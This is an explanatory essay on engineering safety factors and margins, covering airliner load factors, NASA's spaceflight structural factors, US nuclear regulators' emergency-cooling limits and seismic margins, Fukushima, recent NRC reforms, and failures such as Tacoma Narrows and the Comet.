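On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one of its four engines lost power. The captain left the autopilot on and did not use the rudder to correct the uneven thrust. By the time he took over, the aircraft had rolled more than 60 degrees and its nose was dropping. The crew became disoriented because they were in cloud and distrusted their instruments. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes before the captain regained control below the cloud.

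The people on board experienced up to 5g, twice the usual limit load for a heavy transport and well above the ultimate load of 3.75g. The aircraft was damaged but landed safely. This does not show that airliners can generally withstand twice their limit load, because the force on each part of the wing and tail depends on speed, weight and airflow as well as acceleration. The aircraft may also have been stronger than the rules required.

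BOAC Flight 911, a Boeing 707, flew into severe turbulence near Mount Fuji on 5 March 1966 and broke up in the air. The accident report that Zipay and colleagues quote attributes the breakup to a gust load "considerably in excess of the design limit". The load exceeded what the factor covered, which could happen without anyone making a mistake in flying the aircraft or calculating its strength.

Zipay and colleagues list other cases in which aircraft survived or broke up. In 1963 a DC-8 met turbulence and hail and lost an engine in the dive that followed, but the crew landed it. In 1979 a Boeing 727 fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and also landed, with substantial damage. The aircraft that broke up include a Boeing 720 in a thunderstorm in 1963, a Fokker F28 that met a tornado in 1981, and a Boeing 767 in 1991, after one of its thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing,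 deployed in flight.

These cases show that loads in flight can exceed the limit load, and that the factor helps mainly when the excess is modest or brief. They can't show how often the factor saves an aircraft, because milder excursions beyond the limit load rarely become famous. The thrust reverser case is different because the aircraft entered a condition in which its crew could no longer keep it inside the envelope.

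### Why some spacecraft use 1.4

Designers of rockets and missiles have an even stronger reason to save weight, and they have used lower factors since the 1950s. These factors were also negotiated. In 1953 a committee of the US armed services tried to agree on a factor for guided missiles. According to Muller and Schmid, the Navy proposed 1.5 where a failure would endanger people or the launching aircraft and 1.0 everywhere else, while the Air Force had informally settled on 1.25. The committee left the number blank in its next draft so that each service could fill in its own. The final specification of 1959 used 1.25.

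The 1.4 came from the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed spaceplane that the Air Force planned to launch on a large booster. An Air Force laboratory found 1.5 hard to justify for the booster but was unsure how large pressurised tanks would behave in flight. It chose 1.4 against breaking and 1.1 against permanent bending, intending both only for that booster. NASA's programmes later accepted the 1.4 with only 1.0 against permanent bending. Zipay and colleagues say that engineers compensated for the reduction from 1.5 with other safeguards, such as updating the Shuttle's ascent software on launch day to suit the winds.

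In the 1990s a working group of engineers from all the NASA centres made 1.4 the agency's minimum factor for metal structures. They considered a lower factor for robotic craft, which carry no crew, but rejected it because it would save too little weight to justify the added risk. NASA's current standard, *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2014, revalidated in 2022), keeps 1.4 and ties it to testing. Engineers can either build a separate copy and load it to 1.4 times the limit load, or test the craft that will fly to 1.2 times the limit load. If they test the craft that will fly, they must design it with a factor of 1.25 against permanent bending so that the test does not damage it.

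The standard requires more where strength is harder to predict:

| Structure | Minimum factor against breaking |
|---|---|
| Metal, tested | 1.4 |
| Composite at joints or changes of thickness, safety-critical | 2.0 |
| Crew module, under internal pressure | 2.0 |
| Glass on robotic craft, tested | 3.0 |
| Unpressurised glass on robotic craft, by analysis only | 5.0 |
| Load-bearing fabric, where failure could cost a life or the vehicle | 4.0 |

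The standard sets no factor for metal structures that engineers do not test. Projects generally have to use larger factors for them, but a larger factor does not by itself justify skipping the test. The project must argue for its approach and get approval, for instance on the grounds that the structure is simple and its loads are well known, or that engineers have tested a similar one and it behaved as calculated. Modlin and Zipay trace how a factor of 2.0 nevertheless became an unofficial rule for structures that had never been tested. Engineers had accepted that factor early in the Shuttle programme for modifications to payloads that had already passed tests. NASA's Goddard centre recommended 2.6 for untested structures, and the launch shroud of the Skylab space station used 3.0.

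Engineers can use a factor below 1.4 when they know the loads unusually well. For the Shuttle's external fuel tank, Raju and colleagues report a factor of 1.25 on steady loads, such as weight and constant thrust, and 1.4 on the rest. If 80% of the load on a part was steady, its factor was 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.28. If less than 75% was steady, the full 1.4 applied.

Spacecraft loads are usually less certain than aircraft loads. Larsen and Raju explain that aircraft designers have long experience with large fleets, and that airlines can inspect and repair their aircraft, whereas most spacecraft launch once into conditions that are hard to characterise. Engineers therefore multiply early load estimates by an uncertainty factor of at least 1.5, and reduce it as they verify their models. They then apply the safety factor of 1.4 to a load that may already include this extra margin. Larsen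 and Raju call the extra factors arbitrary and complain that the added mass may be impossible to remove later.

### Thin shells

Rockets are largely thin-walled cylinders, which can fail under compression by buckling, when the wall suddenly folds. For example, an empty drinks can may support a person's weight, but a small dent in its side can make it collapse. The usual formulas assume a perfect cylinder, but real ones have slight dents and uneven edges, so they buckle at lower loads than predicted.

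Engineers correct for this by multiplying the predicted buckling load by a knockdown factor, a number below 1, which they apply in addition to the safety factor. Suppose theory predicts that a composite cylinder will buckle at 1,000 kN. With a knockdown factor of 0.65, engineers count on only 650 kN. Since NASA requires them to check buckling at the ultimate load, which is 1.4 times the limit load, the limit load may be at most about 464 kN. The theoretical strength is then about 2.15 times the limit load. The standard also addresses the problem of the windward column by requiring engineers to leave any load that helps prevent buckling unfactored while they multiply the others.

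Knockdown factors come from tests on earlier cylinders, so they can be inaccurate for cylinders built differently. In 2016 NASA added a warning to its standard that the general value of 0.65 for composite shells may not be cautious enough for some designs outside the scope of the original guidance. For metal shells, the old factors have tended to be too cautious. NASA engineers began a research project in 2007 to replace them, and in 2011 and 2013 they compressed full-size aluminium-lithium barrels, 8.4 metres across, until the barrels buckled. The results supported higher knockdown factors for modern stiffened metal barrels, which allow a lighter rocket at the same safety factor.

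## How do nuclear regulators keep a reactor away from its limits?

Nuclear engineers calculate whether a reactor's core would survive a break in its largest pipe, because they cannot cut the pipe of a working reactor to find out. They check parts of the calculation against smaller experiments and keep the calculated result below a limit that a regulator sets. Aircraft engineers can test a prediction more directly, by bending a wing until it breaks.

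In most power reactors, uranium oxide pellets sit inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. Water flows past the tubes and carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, causing a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat, at first about 6% of full power. The emergency cooling system must then return water to the core before the cladding gets too hot.

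### From normal operation to damage

During normal operation the cladding is at roughly 650°F (about 340°C). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to calculate how hot it would get after pipe breaks of many sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. The rule, 10 CFR 50.46 (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*), limits the calculated peak to 2,200°F (1,204°C). It also limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness, limits the hydrogen produced when the metal reacts with steam, and requires the core to keep a shape that water can still cool.

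Calculated peak temperatures are hard to find for most plants. Nuclear Power Blog (2010) gives 2,110°F for Palo Verde in Arizona, which is 90°F below the limit. The blog is a weak source, but it quotes the plant's own safety report.

Damage has no single temperature. Hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat and leaves the metal brittle, so it may shatter when cold water returns. The alloy itself melts only at about 3,360°F. Between normal operation and damage there are therefore several gaps, and different people control them:

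| Gap | What fills it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation to the peak a real accident would reach | The heating that the accident causes, which emergency cooling holds down | Plant designers and operators |
| Real peak to calculated peak | Pessimistic assumptions, or an allowance for uncertainty | Analysts, under the regulator's rules |
| Calculated peak to 2,200°F | Unused room | The operator, who may use it to run at higher power |
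| 2,200°F to damage | A distance chosen from experiments on cladding | The regulator |

The last gap depends on the limit being in the right place. According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), regulators meant the temperature and oxidation limits as proxies for whether water could still cool the core. Later research weakened that connection by finding further ways for cladding to turn brittle in a loss-of-coolant accident, and the NRC proposed new criteria in response in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014). The regulation in force in July 2026 still had the old limits. If cladding fails earlier than regulators assumed when they set those limits, even a correct calculation overstates the operator's protection.

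People outside the agency have also challenged the limits. According to the NRC's *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, the agency denied two petitions from Mark Leyse, who relied on experiments that damaged bundles of fuel rods. In 2022, according to an NRC notice, Ralph Meyer asked the agency to eliminate the temperature and oxidation limits.

### Pessimism at every step

Whether Palo Verde's 90°F margin is as thin as it looks depends on how analysts calculated the 2,110°F. For many years, US rules allowed only one method, which is now in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*. NRC staff count about 40 required and acceptable features in that method, and many of them raise the calculated temperature.

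Analysts must normally assume that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power, in case the instruments read low. They must take the decay heat of fission products from a 1971 draft standard and multiply it by 1.2. They must also assume that the most damaging single failure has disabled part of the emergency cooling equipment, and that a lack of steam never limits the reaction between steam and metal. For pressurised water reactors, they must subtract the emergency water injected early in the accident, on the theory that escaping steam sweeps it out through the break.

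Suppose a reactor has a licensed power of 3,000 megawatts, and at some moment after shutdown the standard puts fission-product decay heat at 3% of power, or 90 megawatts. Appendix K requires 0.03 × 3,000 × 1.02 × 1.2, or about 110 megawatts, which is 22% more heat from only two of the assumptions. Combining pessimistic assumptions in this way is closer to designing a column under six floors as if all six were fully loaded at once, which building codes do not assume.

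The NRC wrote in the Federal Register (1988), the US government's journal of rules, that these very conservative assumptions had served the public well in 1974, when nobody knew much about how emergency cooling would perform. By 1988, research had shown that actual temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones.

But the pessimism hid how large the margin was, and it could also hide mistakes. One formula that Appendix K allowed, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation for heat transfer, overstated cooling under some conditions, which is an error in the dangerous direction. The NRC removed the formula from its approved list in 1988, but let operators with existing approved models keep using it because those models were still very pessimistic overall. The permission ended once changes to a model lowered its calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more. The margin absorbed an error, as the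 workshop hook's factor of 5 does, but in this case, unusually, the error was known.

Pessimistic assumptions about one accident can also distract from others. The largest pipe break usually gives the highest calculated temperature, but small breaks are more likely. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC wanted realistic models of small breaks. It warned that unrealistic calculations can lead to worse equipment and operating procedures.

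### A best estimate with its uncertainty

Since 1988, operators have had the alternative of calculating what would realistically happen, comparing the model with experiments, estimating the uncertainty, and showing "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. For peak temperature, the NRC accepts comparing the 95th percentile of the estimate with the limit.

A common way to find such a value uses a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Analysts run the computer model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs (decay heat, pump performance, heat transfer and so on) at random from their estimated ranges. The chance that any one run falls below the 95th percentile is 0.95, so the chance that all $n$ runs do is $0.95^n$. The chance that at least one run exceeds it is

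$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

With 59 randomly sampled runs, the probability that at least one reaches the 95th percentile is just over 0.95, so analysts can claim with 95% confidence that the hottest run is at or above that percentile. They don't need to know the shape of the distribution, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs.

However, the confidence applies to the model, not directly to the reactor. If the model leaves out a physical process, all 59 runs leave it out. The input ranges are also partly a matter of judgement. Several teams analysed the same experiment in the BEMUSE programme, run by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, and their uncertainty bands differed considerably in width. In 1988 the NRC conceded that nobody could determine the probability by fully rigorous mathematics. Two groups of reviewers were generally favourable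 towards the NRC's method, but they noted that it had not yet been demonstrated for small breaks or for the stage when water refills the core, and some doubted that it could be.

Appendix K gives a number that is probably far too high, without indicating how far. A best estimate gives a more informative number with a stated uncertainty, but that uncertainty covers only the factors the analysts thought to vary.

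The NRC also made rules for errors that operators find later. An operator must report within 30 days if corrections and changes to the model shift the calculated peak temperature by a total of more than 50°F, counting every shift as positive. One correction of +40°F and another of −40°F therefore count as 80°F, even though the peak has not moved. The agency wanted to know about serious errors in a model even when they cancelled out.

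### From margin to power

Suppose an Appendix K calculation gives a peak temperature of 2,150°F, and a best estimate for the same reactor gives a 95th percentile of 1,850°F. The reactor is no safer than before, but the calculated margin below the limit has grown from 50°F to 350°F, and the operator can ask to use some of it.

This was a purpose of the 1988 change. The NRC expected total power to rise by no more than about 5%, because other equipment would limit it, and valued a 5% increase at $18 million to $127 million per plant. It acknowledged that reactors that raised their power would run with less margin below 2,200°F and contain somewhat more radioactive material. It considered the added risk negligible, partly because a large pipe break is so unlikely. Operators could also use the room to change where in the core the power is produced, which would improve safety by reducing radiation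 damage to the steel vessel.

One commenter objected that the rule rested solely on cost savings and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC answered that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as the uncertainty does, and that unnecessary margin takes money and staff away from other safety work. This is reasonable as long as the research concerns the same uncertainty the margin covered, as it largely did in 1988.

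The assumption of 1.02 times licensed power came under the same pressure. Travers (2000) asked the commissioners in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K* to relax it so that some plants could make small, profitable power increases. If better instruments reduce the measurement error to 0.4%, the operator can analyse the accident at 1.004 times licensed power and raise licensed power by about 1.6% without changing the power assumed in the analysis. In November 2026 the NRC assigned legal challenges to such increases to its fastest track, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

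The NEA set up a group in 2003 because its members worried about the combined effect of several changes, such as higher power, longer plant life and fuel that stays longer in the reactor. Each change may be acceptable by itself, and a plant could pass every individual test while many possible accidents moved closer to the limits. The group proposed adding up how often a limit would be exceeded across all accident sequences, so that regulators could see this loss of safety margin.

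### Earthquakes larger than the design earthquake

Designers choose an earthquake strength at which the plant must still be able to shut down safely. Because a stronger earthquake could hit the site, a seismic margin assessment estimates how much shaking the plant could take beyond that level.

Engineers describe each part by its median capacity $A_m$, the ground acceleration at which it has an even chance of failing. They then allow for two spreads, one for random variation between earthquakes ($\sigma_R$) and one for the engineers' imperfect knowledge of the part's strength ($\sigma_U$):

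$$A_{\text{HCLPF}} = A_m\, e^{-1.65(\sigma_R + \sigma_U)}$$

A component's "high confidence of low probability of failure" (HCLPF) capacity is the ground acceleration at which engineers are about 95% confident that its chance of failure is below 5%. A tank with a median capacity of 0.9g and spreads of 0.3 each for randomness and uncertainty has an HCLPF capacity of about 0.33g. If the design earthquake is 0.2g, the safety factor is about 1.67, the minimum the NRC expects for the whole plant in new standard designs.

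To work out the capacity of the whole plant, engineers list the equipment needed to shut the reactor down and keep it cool. The plant's capacity is that of the weakest item on the list, except that where either of two items would do, only the stronger one counts. If a pump can take 0.5g, the tank 0.33g, and two alternative power supplies 0.3g and 0.4g, the plant's capacity is 0.33g, and strengthening the pump would not raise it. The assessment therefore shows which part to fix first, which a single overall factor would not.

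Experience suggests that seismic margins are often generous. In July 2007 an earthquake shook the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan at up to about 2.5 times the design level. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found the safety equipment in much better condition than they had expected. Designers had made cautious choices at many stages, and steel and reinforced concrete can deform a lot before they fail.

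### Cliff edges and the Fukushima sea wall

A building on ground 10 metres above sea level stays dry when a wave reaches 9.9 metres, but at 11 metres water may pour into its basement. The IAEA calls this a cliff-edge effect, in which a small change in some condition abruptly puts the plant into a severely abnormal state.

On 11 March 2011 a very large earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and they shut down. The earthquake cut the plant's connection to the power grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. The shaking exceeded the design level at some of the reactors, but the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident found no sign that it had damaged the main safety features. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami of around 14 metres reached the site.

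The Fukushima Daiichi plant's protection against a tsunami depended mainly on the height of its ground, although people often blame the height of the sea wall. Its breakwaters were there to shelter the harbour. The ground was 10 metres high at the four oldest reactors, and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had most recently estimated before the 2011 accident that the largest tsunami would reach 6.1 metres. Those buildings therefore had a safety factor of about 1.6, slightly more than an airliner's 1.5.

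The wave rose about 4 metres above that ground, and the damage was far out of proportion to the excess. Most of the generators and much of the electrical switchgear were in basements or on low floors, so the water disabled both the main supply and its backups. Operators eventually lost the means to cool the three reactors, and their cores melted. One air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor kept running, and operators used it to cool that reactor and the fifth.

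Two errors combined here, and a larger safety factor would have corrected only the first. TEPCO expected too low a wave and had reason to suspect this, because in 2008 its engineers had used a government assessment of offshore earthquakes to calculate a possible height of 15.7 metres. The second error was the plant's layout. A plant at the same ground height with watertight rooms, or with generators on a hill, might have lost some equipment but kept its cores cool. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but stood on ground nearly 15 metres high. It met a wave of about 13 metres and shut down safely.

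After the Fukushima accident, European regulators used stress tests to find the point at which plants would fail. Operators had to consider steadily worse floods and earthquakes until something essential failed, then report what it was. The NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators. The IAEA now requires designers to leave adequate margin beyond the design hazard for the equipment that would prevent a large release. Deliberate attack is a separate problem because attackers can target a plant's weakest part.

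### The argument over excessive conservatism

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He accused the NRC of trying to insulate Americans "from the most remote risks" without regard for the cost, and ordered a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months. According to the order, 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order also notes that other energy sources carry risks, such as pollution.

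The strongest part of the case is that a margin can lead to deaths if it stops a safe reactor from replacing a coal plant. The count of reactors is weaker evidence, because construction costs and low demand for electricity also discouraged companies from building, and the order does not separate these causes from regulation. It also does not identify which margins are too large, whereas the NRC's cooling research had done so by 1988.

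In July 2026 the NRC published its main response, a proposal of more than 550 pages titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency estimated that the proposal would save it and the industry a total of $1.86 billion.

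Several of the proposals directly concern margins. The NRC would set numerical thresholds to separate accidents that a plant must fully withstand from rarer ones that call for less stringent treatment. Applicants could propose their own risk-based criteria in place of prescriptive ones. They would no longer have to analyse the sudden ejection or drop of a control rod, and could propose another accident to analyse instead. Operators could also make some changes to their analysis methods without prior NRC review if they adopted an approved programme for checking models and quantifying uncertainty.

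The change to methods matters most for best-estimate analysis, because a best estimate can be no better than the model behind it. In 1988 the NRC said that twenty years of experience had shown that the most effective way to review a new model was independent analysis with independent methods. Under the proposal, the NRC would check an operator's procedures more often than it would redo the analysis.

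The NRC has long required plants to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which pushes them to stay well below the legal limits. A separate proposal would drop that standard as too subjective and conservative in practice, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The order had also invited the agency to consider declaring some doses categorically safe, but the agency declined because the scientific evidence did not support a threshold. It kept the model in which harm rises in proportion to dose. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the specific exposure limits based on that model would not change, although Mondaq notes higher thresholds for some public doses and releases.

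The NRC has proposed a choice for very small reactors that resembles the one from 1988. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), applicants would have to show that an accident would cause a dose of no more than 1 rem at the site boundary. They could analyze either a bounding worst case or a more realistic one that leaves out "excessively conservative assumptions". The agency would also cap the fuel at 10 tonnes, as extra protection that does not depend on the accident analysis.

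Some critics of these changes do not oppose nuclear power. McGuire, commenting for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wrote that the NRC must keep guardrails that adequately protect health and the environment while it becomes more efficient. The Union of Concerned Scientists was sceptical of a rule, finalised in October 2026, that lets applicants reuse test data from reactors built for the Energy and Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that some commenters feared the rule would bypass independent oversight, and that the NRC replied it would still review every application itself.

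How well the NRC can do this depends on its staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its "most experienced folks". In November the NRC also moved to narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who had examined its uncertainty method in the 1980s and the power assumption in 2000. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop regularly reviewing the agency's safety research. The committee's chairman supported the change, which takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December 2026.

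## Do safety factors cover failures nobody foresaw?

Engineers disagree about which uncertainties a safety factor covers. Some say it protects against mistakes and unknown dangers as well as heavy loads. Others say it covers only a few specific things, and that if it saves a structure from anything else, that is luck. When the NRC argued in 1988 that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty does, it assumed that engineers know which uncertainty a factor covers.

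### Two lists

Hansson takes the broad view. According to the standard accounts he cites, by the engineers Franz Knoll and F. Moses, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than the designers foresaw
2. materials worse than they foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
4. failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
5. human error, for instance in the design.

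Only the first two are well suited to probability estimates, and even for those, tests on a material often can't show which of two standard probability curves fits its strength. The curves nearly agree in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes, where failures happen.

Zipay and colleagues, the NASA engineers, take the narrow view that the safety factor covers excess loads, the distortion these cause, and slightly thin parts. They say it does not cover errors in the structural analysis, poor design, variation in material strength, or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes or missing parts. If the factor happens to save an aircraft that has a missing part, they call this "merely a serendipitous occurrence".

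Only higher loads clearly appear on both lists, partly because aerospace engineers deal with the other problems separately, through cautious strength values, inspection and full-scale ground tests. Hansson's list fits a single overall factor, like those structural engineers used for a century, better than it fits a modern aircraft.

It also fits modern building codes poorly, since the factors in the new Eurocode make no allowance for gross errors. Knoll had already complained about this trend in *Commentary on the basic philosophy and recent development of safety margins* (1976). He found that human error was the major source of structural failure and proposed a set of partial factors, one of which would represent it. He also argued that the Canadian building code of 1975 had cut margins to unacceptably low levels.

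An example illustrates the concern in the NASA paper. The Space Shuttle's rules let an analyst assume a thickness up to 1.10 times the minimum on the drawing. Suppose a sheet has an average thickness of 2.0 mm and a minimum of 1.8 mm. The analyst uses 1.98 mm, but a sheet of 1.8 mm still passes inspection. Under a pulling load, the stress in that sheet is 10% higher than calculated, so a safety factor of 1.5 is really 1.36. If a separate error also makes the calculated stress a sixth too low, the factor falls to about 1.14, and a load 15% above the limit load breaks the part.

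The factor has absorbed the analyst's mistake, as Hansson would predict, but it used strength meant for heavy loads, so the structure survives only if no such load occurs. An engineer who relied on the factor to cover both would be counting the same strength twice. The two accounts are compatible on this point because Hansson describes what extra strength can do, while Zipay and colleagues describe what an engineer may rely on it to do.

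They do disagree about the factor's purpose. Zipay and colleagues argue that it cannot be meant to correct errors in computer modelling because it is older than computers. This argument is weak because engineers made mistakes with slide rules too, and in 1939 an Air Corps engineer defended the factor of 1.5 partly because stress analysis was inaccurate. Their rule that nobody should rely on the factor to cover modelling errors is easier to defend than their historical argument.

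### A bridge that was strong enough

Hansson's fourth item, unknown failure mechanisms, is harder to test because few failures come from a mechanism that the designers had not considered. The most famous possible example is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State that fell on 7 November 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

The board that the US government appointed to investigate found the bridge "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces, including wind" (quoted in Griggs 2022). Static forces are steady, but the bridge failed because the wind set it oscillating. The board noted that criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones.

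The deck had moved up and down in waves from time to time since it was built. Shortly after 10 a.m. on the day of the collapse, a band that held the north cable to the middle of the deck slipped, and the deck began to twist, up to 45 degrees each way. Engineers still dispute the details, but *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, published by the state's transport department, gives torsional flutter as the main explanation. The wind broke into swirls when it hit the solid, eight-foot-deep girder along the edge of the deck. The swirls twisted the deck, the deck sprang back, and its own movement came to control the swirls, so that each twist helped produce the next.

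A simplified equation shows why strength mattered so little:

$$I\ddot{\theta} + (c - aU)\,\dot{\theta} + k\theta = 0$$

Here θ is the angle of twist, $I$ is the deck's resistance to being set in rotation, $k$ is its stiffness, and $U$ is the wind speed. The damping $c$ measures how quickly the deck loses energy as it moves, and $a$ measures how much energy the moving deck takes from the wind. Any twist dies away when $U$ is below $c/a$ and grows when $U$ is above it.

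The strength of the steel does not appear in the equation. It only determines how far the deck can twist before something breaks. If the twist grew by 5% in each cycle, at the observed 12 cycles per minute, a deck that could withstand twice as much twist would last another 14 cycles, or about 70 seconds. The real deck twisted for roughly an hour before most of the main span fell, so its motion cannot have grown this steadily. Even so, extra strength alone could only have delayed the collapse.

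More steel in a different shape could have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Its main span was 350 times the depth of its deck and 72 times the width, which made it very flexible. An earlier design by Clark Eldridge had a truss 25 feet deep instead of the shallow solid girders. According to WSDOT, bridge engineers who have studied that design believe it would still be standing. The state chose the girders partly because they were cheaper, and they were adequate under the theory accepted at the time. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950 and is still in use, has trusses 33 feet deep.

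The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did not foresee its collapse, but wind had destroyed bridges before. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering, published a history of suspension bridges that had suffered from the same kind of instability. John Roebling had deliberately made the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 stable in wind. Tacoma's designers did not know the mechanism because their profession had forgotten it. The last major failure had been in 1889, and designers in the 1930s blamed the old collapses on heavy traffic and bad workmanship.

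### An airliner that passed its pressure test

The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers, and its British maker, de Havilland, gave its cabin more margin than the rules required. At cruising height, the pressure inside the cabin was 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than outside, a difference about 50% greater than in other airliners of the time. British rules required the cabin to withstand twice this difference without bursting. De Havilland designed it to withstand 2.5 times the difference and tested it to 2 times.

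According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland tested the cabin at double its working pressure because it believed that a cabin which survived this undamaged would never fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements, shared this belief. Both expected a margin against bursting under a single high pressure to cover a different failure mode, cracking under thousands of ordinary pressurizations.

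On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April another fell into the sea near Naples, killing 21. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900, although de Havilland, the manufacturer, had expected the Comet to last about 10,000 flights. Investigators then put a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin burst after 3,060 cycles, including 1,230 from real flights, and the failure began at the corner of a window.

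In 1953, before these accidents, the company ran its own fatigue test. The test cabin lasted 16,000 cycles at working pressure, after 2,000 cycles at slightly above it. But it had also been loaded about 30 times to between one and two times working pressure. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains how those loadings spoiled the test.

The Comet's windows had squarish corners, where the stress was far higher than in the surrounding metal. At twice the normal cabin pressure, the metal in these corners stretched permanently. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched part. Later pressure cycles had to overcome this squeeze before they could pull the corner apart, so cracks grew more slowly. The Comets that airlines flew had never been pressurized to that level, so they lacked this protection and lasted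 about 1,000 flights.

The court's technical advisers pointed out that the test cabin was also only a section of the fuselage, closed off by a stiff wall near the windows that may have changed the stresses there. The FAA nevertheless attributes the cabin's long life largely to the overpressure tests. A 1956 British rule required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a complete cabin that they had not used for strength tests.

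De Havilland's calculations also left out the peak stress at the corners, which mattered more than the average. The company estimated an average of 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of metal near the corners, against a breaking strength of about 65,000. That gives a safety factor of 2.3 for the average, but the peak was much higher. The company thought that no calculation of the peak would be reliable and preferred to trust its tests. The court did not blame the company, since this was accepted practice.

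A larger static margin could have helped if it had applied to the corner. In a common approximation, the number of cycles $N$ that a part survives depends on the stress $S$ in each cycle:

$$N = C\,S^{-m}$$

where $C$ and $m$ are constants for the material and the shape of the part. With $m = 4$, an illustrative value, a part must carry about 44% less stress to last ten times as long. The Air Registration Board was already thinking along these lines in June 1953, when it suggested that door and window frames might have to withstand three times the working pressure to pass a proposed fatigue test.

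Fatigue also needs a larger margin than static strength does. The two modern airliner wings that Boeing and Airbus broke on the ground failed within about five percentage points of the target. The Comet cabins failed after 900, 1,290 and 3,060 cycles, a spread of more than threefold. A factor of 1.5 covers a good deal of uncertainty about static strength but very little about fatigue life.

### What surveys of failures show

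Most structures that fail do so for more ordinary reasons than Tacoma or the Comet. In 1976 the engineers Matousek and Schneider examined 800 failures from insurance company files and concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of them. *Analysis of Structural Failures* assessed 23 major accidents for causes other than chance variation in load and strength, and found that human error was the dominant reason. One breakdown attributes 80% of failures to human error and 20% to load.

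These findings are not directly comparable. Human error can mean a slip in arithmetic, a decision to save money or a failure to know something that others knew, and the widest definition includes Tacoma. The 23 accidents were major ones, and the study scored them by judgement. Insurers' files contain only failures that led to claims. Still, the findings all support the same conclusion despite their different samples and methods.

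Truly unknown failure mechanisms seem to be rare. The Bragg committee, which investigated collapses of temporary supports on British building sites in the 1970s, found that hardly any were caused by problems beyond existing technology. If so, human error, the fifth item on Hansson's list, matters much more in practice than unknown mechanisms, the fourth.

Surveys of structural failures can't show that safety factors do nothing about human error, because they count only the structures that failed. Thorburn and MacArthur come close to making that claim when they say that adjusting partial factors affects only serviceability and economy. Suppose that 100 buildings contain a serious design error and that the safety margin prevents collapse in 95 of them. A survey would count five collapses, all attributed to human error, and leave out the other 95 buildings. The surveys also make load look like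 a minor cause, because engineers choose their factors to prevent failures from load.

The surveys show that many errors are too large for the safety margin or of a kind it doesn't protect against. *System Reliability*, a chapter on calculating the safety of whole structures, says that its methods leave out human error, and that failures are therefore much more common than the methods predict. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, a review from 1987, discusses why design codes have such trouble with errors. One reason is that errors have no typical size. A code writer can measure how much the strength of steel varies, but can't predict how badly an engineer will misread a drawing.

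Some errors cause a structure to fail no matter how large its safety factor is. In April 1995, a wooden viewing platform on New Zealand's South Island fell 30 metres with 18 people on it, killing 14. The main technical cause was that the builders had not properly connected the platform to its foundation, so timber twice as strong would not have prevented the collapse.

### When a margin helps against the unforeseen

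A margin helps when the unforeseen cause acts through the quantity that has the margin. Suppose a part has a safety factor $F$ against some failure mode, such as snapping. Something that nobody foresaw multiplies the load by $a$ and the strength by $b$. The part survives if

$$\frac{a}{b} < F$$

If the load is 20% higher than expected and the strength is 10% lower, the structure needs a safety factor of at least 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.33, so a factor of 1.5 is enough. This is true whether the load is higher because of a storm, a heavier lorry or an arithmetic error.

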